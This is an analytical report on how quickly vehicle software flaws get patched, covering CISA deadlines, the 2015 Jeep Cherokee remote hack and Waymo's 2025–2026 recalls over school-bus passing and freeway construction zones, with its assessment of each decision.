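CISA has moved much faster. In 2019 it gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems, and in 2021 it usually allowed two weeks for any flaw on its new list of known exploited vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA issued its new directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), in June. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that agencies must fix, disable or disconnect the most dangerous systems within three calendar days, partly because hackers now use AI.

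The directive's three-day deadline applies only to some flaws. According to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, priority depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. The security firm Tenable counts 16 resulting tiers and says that in the most urgent one, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. CISA (2026) tells agencies to defer work on lower-risk flaws, which makes sense when attackers use so few of them. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that CISA has also encouraged organisations outside government to adopt similar policies.

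The PHP flaws were an early test of these deadlines. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws and that agencies had until Thursday to patch them. That left almost no time to test a patch on a copy of the system first. But CISA's directives don't cover national security systems, so this deadline probably did not apply to the NSA's classified network.

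UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a security management system certified by an approval authority. They must monitor their vehicles for attacks, report to the authority at least once a year, and mitigate threats within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. ISO/SAE 21434 supplies much of the method for finding new vulnerabilities and deciding how to treat each risk, but it also sets no deadline. This flexibility suits an industry whose products vary so much, but a carmaker may learn only after an attack how quickly it was expected to act. A patch sent over the air must also satisfy Regulation 156.

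CISA's option to disconnect is the most useful idea here for a robotaxi company. Three days is too short for full re-validation, but it may be long enough to switch off a vulnerable link while testing continues. This works only if the cars can drive safely without the link. If they need it to get help from remote staff, the company must park them while it is off.

### The 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack

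In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter, was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the demonstration, but it also involved the drivers behind him without their consent. The researchers cut the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl among trucks. Later, in a car park, they disabled its brakes at low speed.

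The researchers gained access through the entertainment system, which connected to the Sprint cellular network. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), they say they first told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, in October 2014 about an exposed service, and explained in May 2015 that an attacker could reach it over the cellular network. The company released a patch on 16 July, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. *Wired* published its story on 21 July.

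The temporary protection took effect two days later, when a block in the cellular network cut off remote access to the vulnerable service. On 24 July Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles to install the patch. The company said it knew of no injuries or accidents connected with the flaw, so accident records alone would not have revealed the danger.

Blocking the network first was a good decision. It protected every car on that network at once, required no action from owners, and left the software in the cars unchanged, so it could not introduce a driving fault. The permanent patch was still necessary because the block did not stop an attacker who connected through a car's own Wi-Fi, and it lasted only as long as the network operator kept it in place.

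The timing is harder to defend. Since the block was working within two days of the article, Fiat Chrysler could probably have arranged it in May, when the company learned about cellular access. A network operator can block traffic quietly, so an earlier block need not have drawn attention to the flaw, even if the company feared it would.

### Keeping security fixes away from driving code

A security patch needs much less re-testing if the part it changes cannot affect how the car drives. Designers therefore put a gateway between the components that communicate with the outside world and the computers that drive the car. The gateway passes only a short list of permitted messages. If engineers patch the cellular software without changing the gateway, most of the earlier evidence that the car drives safely still applies.

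A gateway is useful only if the components it guards against cannot change it, and the Cherokee's could be changed. It was a separate chip between the entertainment computer and the network that carried commands to the engine and brakes. Miller and Valasek found that they could rewrite the chip's software from the entertainment computer because the chip didn't check who had written the new version.

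Separation can also fail without an attacker, as it did when the 2025 update to the Jeep Wrangler's communications module cut drive power. To guard against this, engineers can test the driving side against the worst failures of the communications side, such as sending invalid messages, flooding the gateway with messages or cutting out on a freeway. If the car drives safely in all these tests, a later patch to the communications side is very unlikely to make the car crash. After such a patch, the company could repeat only the simulated drives that involve remote commands, perhaps 300 of its 10,000, and run a short track test of the complete car.

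Some security fixes have to change the software that controls driving. To stop forged commands inside the car, engineers might have the brake computer check a cryptographic code on every message. The check takes time, and at 65 mph a 50-millisecond delay lets the car travel almost a metre and a half further before it starts to brake. Even if the average delay looks harmless, the longest may be dangerous, because the processor is likely to be busiest when there are many people and vehicles around the car. Engineers should therefore measure the delay in crowded scenes.

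The check can also reject genuine messages. For example, each remote stop command might carry the time it was sent, so that an attacker cannot record one and replay it later. A car whose clock is wrong might then ignore a genuine command from remote staff. The fix would still pass every test for forged messages, so someone also has to test whether the car rejects genuine ones.

A patch to a shared operating system or processor is harder still, because the driving code runs on top of it and no gateway separates them. In January 2018 Intel told customers to stop installing its fix for a processor vulnerability called Spectre, because the fix was making some computers restart unexpectedly. Such a patch on a robotaxi would require nearly all the driving tests, and disconnecting the car from outside networks would be a safer first step.

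Even a sound patch can do harm during installation. In August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Based on earlier updates, about 0.003% of the devices could be expected to stop working completely, or 14 if every patient had the update. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient. The FDA recommended discussing the update at the next regular appointment. For patients who could not do without their pacemaker, it told doctors to consider installing the update where temporary pacing equipment was available.

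## Waymo's school bus and freeway fixes, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 Waymo sent its robotaxis an urgent fix to stop them from passing school buses. Over the following year it released several more fixes, mostly for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. These are probably the best documented urgent fixes to any driverless fleet, because American law requires manufacturers to describe the events behind each recall.

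Two groups inside Waymo make most of the decisions described in the filings. The Field Safety Committee reviews incidents soon after they happen and orders urgent fixes and driving restrictions. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall and also rules on new releases.

### A regression at school bus stops

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car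 waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

The feature was not new, so engineers who tested only the prediction method could easily have missed the problem. To find it through a change impact analysis, they would have had to trace the predictions into every function that used them. Waymo does not say in the filing whether anyone did this, or whether its simulated drives included a stopped school bus.

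| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release across most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix and starts a risk analysis |
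| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 affected systems |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |

Waymo's monitoring detected the 22 September event, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case. School Transportation News reported that a video from the same day showed a Waymo car illegally passing a bus that was unloading children, though it is unclear whether this was the same event. Media reports prompted the federal investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

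The committee approved the fix 38 days after the first known event. Part of that delay is understandable, because one slow pass is easy to dismiss. Running the cars near school buses without restrictions after 17 October is harder to defend, because a federal investigation into that behaviour was already open.

### The decision to release the fix

By 30 October, Waymo's engineers had found the cause and written a fix. The cars received it between 6 and 18 days later.

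Releasing the fix quickly was a sound decision. The known fault could have killed a child, and the fix made the cars more likely to stay stopped. If it went wrong, the most likely result was that a car would wait too long at a bus. Waymo also staged the release. One weakness is that Waymo bundled the fix with other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses.

Waymo had at least two other options. It could have returned to a version from before the August release, which should have been free of the fault, though this would have undone the release's other changes. It could also have kept its cars off the road around school hours. The Austin Independent School District in Texas demanded this in November, for more than eight hours a day (5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon), according to School Transportation News. Waymo refused. A narrower restriction, such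 as keeping cars without passengers away from known bus stops at those times, would have disrupted service much less. Waymo mentions neither a rollback nor a restriction in the filing.

The risk analysis came late. The committee started the analysis on the day it approved the fix, and the Safety Board reviewed the issue on 2 December, 15 days after the last car had been updated. The fix was worth releasing regardless of the results, but Waymo needed them in early November to decide whether the cars could safely keep driving near school buses during the rollout.

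The violations continued during the rollout. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five happened after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said updates were in place to solve the problem. In one of the five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

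FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. The last five therefore happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix. Some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software, so these violations are not evidence that the fix failed. But if Waymo did say on 5 November that the updates were in place, the statement was premature, because the 13-day rollout began that day.

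Five passings in nine days is also more than twice the district's average of 1.5 a week. That could be chance, but it suggests that Austin should have been among the first cities to get the fix, both to protect its students and because Waymo could learn soonest whether the fix worked in a place with frequent violations. Waymo did not say in the filing which cities got it first.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at the times the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board chose a recall eight days later. Every car already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put the defect and its history on the public record.

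### Passings after every car had the fix

The violations continued after 17 November. The district's police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, described a car that passed a bus on 1 December while students were boarding. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour session with seven school buses. School Transportation News reports that the district recorded "another two or three violations" after that. By late January the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

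Waymo's recall report, dated 10 December, does not mention the 1 December case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus. It lists 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November. Waymo may have attributed the December case, and several of the district's 19 earlier cases, to something else.

There is good evidence that at least one later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

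The November fix was for cars that drove on because their software treated them as blocking someone. This car stayed stopped until a remote staff member gave it a wrong answer. Six weeks earlier, on 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo when remote staff could let a car proceed past a stopped school bus.

The car's query also suggests that its software had not determined whether the bus's signals were on. Waymo said it had already gathered data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo may therefore have fixed one fault and left a second, in recognising the signals, for later. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

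Waymo defends itself partly by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its safety chief, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The January incident partly supports the comparison, because five other vehicles passed the same bus, but one of them was following the Waymo car and may have copied it. The overall crash record is also weak evidence of how the cars behave at a bus stop.

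Pickford, an official with the district's police, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". This was a little unfair, because the rate of violations in Austin fell. The district recorded four more violations in the ten weeks after 14 November. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced 10 or 11, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about 2%. Waymo's claim of a "material improvement" is therefore plausible. Koopman is also right, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall did not fully address the problem.

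At least one more passing occurred in Austin, on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

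The fix may have worked better than this suggests, because the period after it was probably much longer than the period before it. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had dropped by almost three-quarters. NHTSA's total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change in the rate.

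Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March. If accurate, this is encouraging, because at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. But passing a school bus does not always lead to a citation, and the first known event, in September 2025, led to none.

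### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo started opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Within a year it had twice taken its cars off freeways nationwide.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | The Field Safety Committee starts reviewing these events and restricts freeway driving |
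| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 systems |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 29 June | The last driverless vehicle has the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
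| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The account of April and May comes from the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June. In April, the committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving from the day after five of the six occurred. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that this first restriction applied to Phoenix.

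Waymo lifted the freeway restriction after "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. This condition for lifting it was the weak point, because the mitigations were a workaround. They could keep cars away from closures that Waymo knew about, but the cars had failed to recognise closure signs, and the filing mentions no software repair for that at this stage. If the restriction covered only Phoenix, cars with the same weakness also kept using freeways in other cities.

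Waymo attributed the seven Bay Area events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Knowing about a planned closure helps little if a car steers between the cones to avoid something else. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that a couple was on board when their car drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

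This time the committee set a stricter condition: freeway driving would stay restricted until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information before deciding on a recall. It could wait because the cars were off the freeways. The recall covered software versions from as far back as March 2022, so the weakness was long-standing and Waymo could not fix it by returning to an older version.

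Waymo told NHTSA in an updated report on 2 July that the new software in its June repair recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. As part of the repair, Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

Recall law did not require NHTSA to approve the fixes before Waymo installed them. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, still describes the remedy as under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before.

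Waymo does not describe the tests needed to judge whether it returned to freeways too soon. It resumed freeway service nine days after the first installation, starting in Phoenix. Driving on surface streets in those nine days would have revealed almost nothing about freeway construction zones. Waymo may have spent the previous weeks testing the software on freeways with trained operators on board, which could have supported the restart well. It also resumed service four days before every car had the software, which was safe only if it kept the remaining cars off freeways. Waymo does not say in the report whether it did.

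### Closed lanes again

Cars entered closed lanes eight times in 37 days, and the published accounts of the autumn recall list no events before 1 October. If there were none between the June restart and then, the repair would have looked successful for 14 weeks.

Waymo responded more slowly in the autumn than in the spring. In April and May, the committee had restricted freeway driving the day after a cluster of events. In the autumn, freeway service continued through all eight events, although Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's DMV referred to "corrective actions and restrictions" already in place. Waymo should arguably have stopped freeway service again after any one of the eight, because each was a sign that the June remedy was incomplete. A recurring fault may have come to seem normal, as with the shuttle's O-rings,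 though the public record does not show what Waymo's committee discussed in October.

Relying on the 6 November update was a gamble even before it failed. The fleet had had eight events in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an event to be 95% confident that the update had lowered the rate, and longer if several cars tended to enter the same closure together, as the events of April and May suggest. Waymo could have collected this evidence with trained operators on board while keeping the public off freeways. It kept the service open instead, and three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

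The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents. In the first, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, while the recall lists an incident involving three cars on 9 November. These could be separate incidents, or one of the dates could be wrong. In the second, a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

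The order was narrower than the suspension that ended Cruise's driverless service in 2023. It barred Waymo's cars from freeways, where the fault appeared, but still allowed them on city streets. It will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets days after the California order, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The same software was driving on freeways outside California, including in Phoenix and Miami, so it would have been better to stop everywhere at once.

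The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems and has no permanent remedy. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo was still working on one and was relying on the freeway pause, much as it has relied on weather restrictions since the flood recall. Nothing published in the first days of December appears to report a change.

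### The recall over police hand signals

On 19 November, after a collision, Waymo also filed a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests that the car moved off once it could no longer see the officer, whereas a human driver would normally remember the instruction.

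Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. In the school bus recall, it also made the repair before reporting it publicly. This order gets the repair to the cars sooner, but nobody outside the company can question the repair until the whole fleet is running it.

A test for this fault should cover an officer who stands in plain sight, one who steps behind a van, one who is replaced by a colleague, and one who leaves for good, since a car that follows an old instruction for too long could block the intersection. Waymo has not said publicly which of these cases it tested.

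### Did the process work?

Waymo presents recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and this view has reasonable support. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus event without relying on a citation or complaint. In the spring, the company restricted freeway driving within a day of each cluster of events. It reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the freeway faults, and the rate of school bus violations in Austin probably fell after the fix.

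The lack of collisions is limited evidence of safety because there were few events. Waymo counted 24 entries into closed freeway areas. Under the zero-failure rule, the lack of collisions in those entries shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in eight such entries end in a collision. Austin and Atlanta schools recorded about 30 bus passings, so the limit for those is about one in ten. Both limits may be too low, because the rule assumes independent events and several cars may have entered the same empty lane on the same night.

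Koopman drew the opposite conclusion in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* in June 2026, before the autumn events. He argued that the repeated failures cast doubt on the credibility of Waymo's validation of quick fixes. He also asked why the company had not treated those fixes as recalls from the start, since it later accepted that the faults were safety defects.

His criticism best fits the April workaround and the update of 6 November. Both made the cars less likely to encounter closed lanes, but the cars could still enter any they did encounter. The criticism fits the June repair less well, because Waymo changed several behaviours and kept the cars off freeways for five weeks. That repair still did not solve the problem, and the mistake may have been too much confidence in a serious repair. The school bus fix falls in between. It seems to have helped with the fault that Waymo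 diagnosed, but the company described the problem too narrowly when it told a school district that it was resolved.

On this record, Waymo has therefore been better at monitoring and restricting its vehicles than at judging when a repair is finished. That judgement will matter more as the fleet grows. The recalls covered 3,067 systems in late 2025 and 4,488 vehicles a year later, and Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000. At the rate of October and early November, a fleet of that size would enter a closed freeway lane about once a day.

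### Missing from the filings

Waymo wrote that it released the school bus fix after "successful validation", but the June freeway report does not mention validation. The filings do not show whether Waymo completed full re-validation or only partial re-testing, perhaps deferring track tests or supervised driving. The first installation came six days after the decision of 30 October, but testing could have begun earlier that month, so the interval does not show whether Waymo skipped any tests.

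These other details would help an outsider judge the decisions:

- how many cars received each fix first, and what result would have stopped the rollout
- how often the cars met stopped school buses or freeway closures without incident
- when Waymo lifted the April freeway restriction, and on what evidence
- whether anyone formally accepted the risk of normal service while the fixes were unfinished
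- the "other events" that the committee considered in May but did not describe

The gaps do not show that Waymo concealed anything. NHTSA's form has fields for a chronology and a description of the remedy, but none for test results. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both the school bus and the June freeway reports, though it explained part of the cause elsewhere in each.

NHTSA can demand more than the form requires. On 3 December 2025, it asked Waymo for every relevant test with its dates, criteria and findings, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and the procedures that could lead Waymo to ground the fleet. Full answers would settle most of the questions about the school bus fix.

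They would not answer Koopman's question about how many quick fixes Waymo has made without a recall or a news story. The failures described here could be a small share of the total if most of those fixes worked, but if some failed without being reported, the public record makes Waymo's fixes look more reliable than they are.
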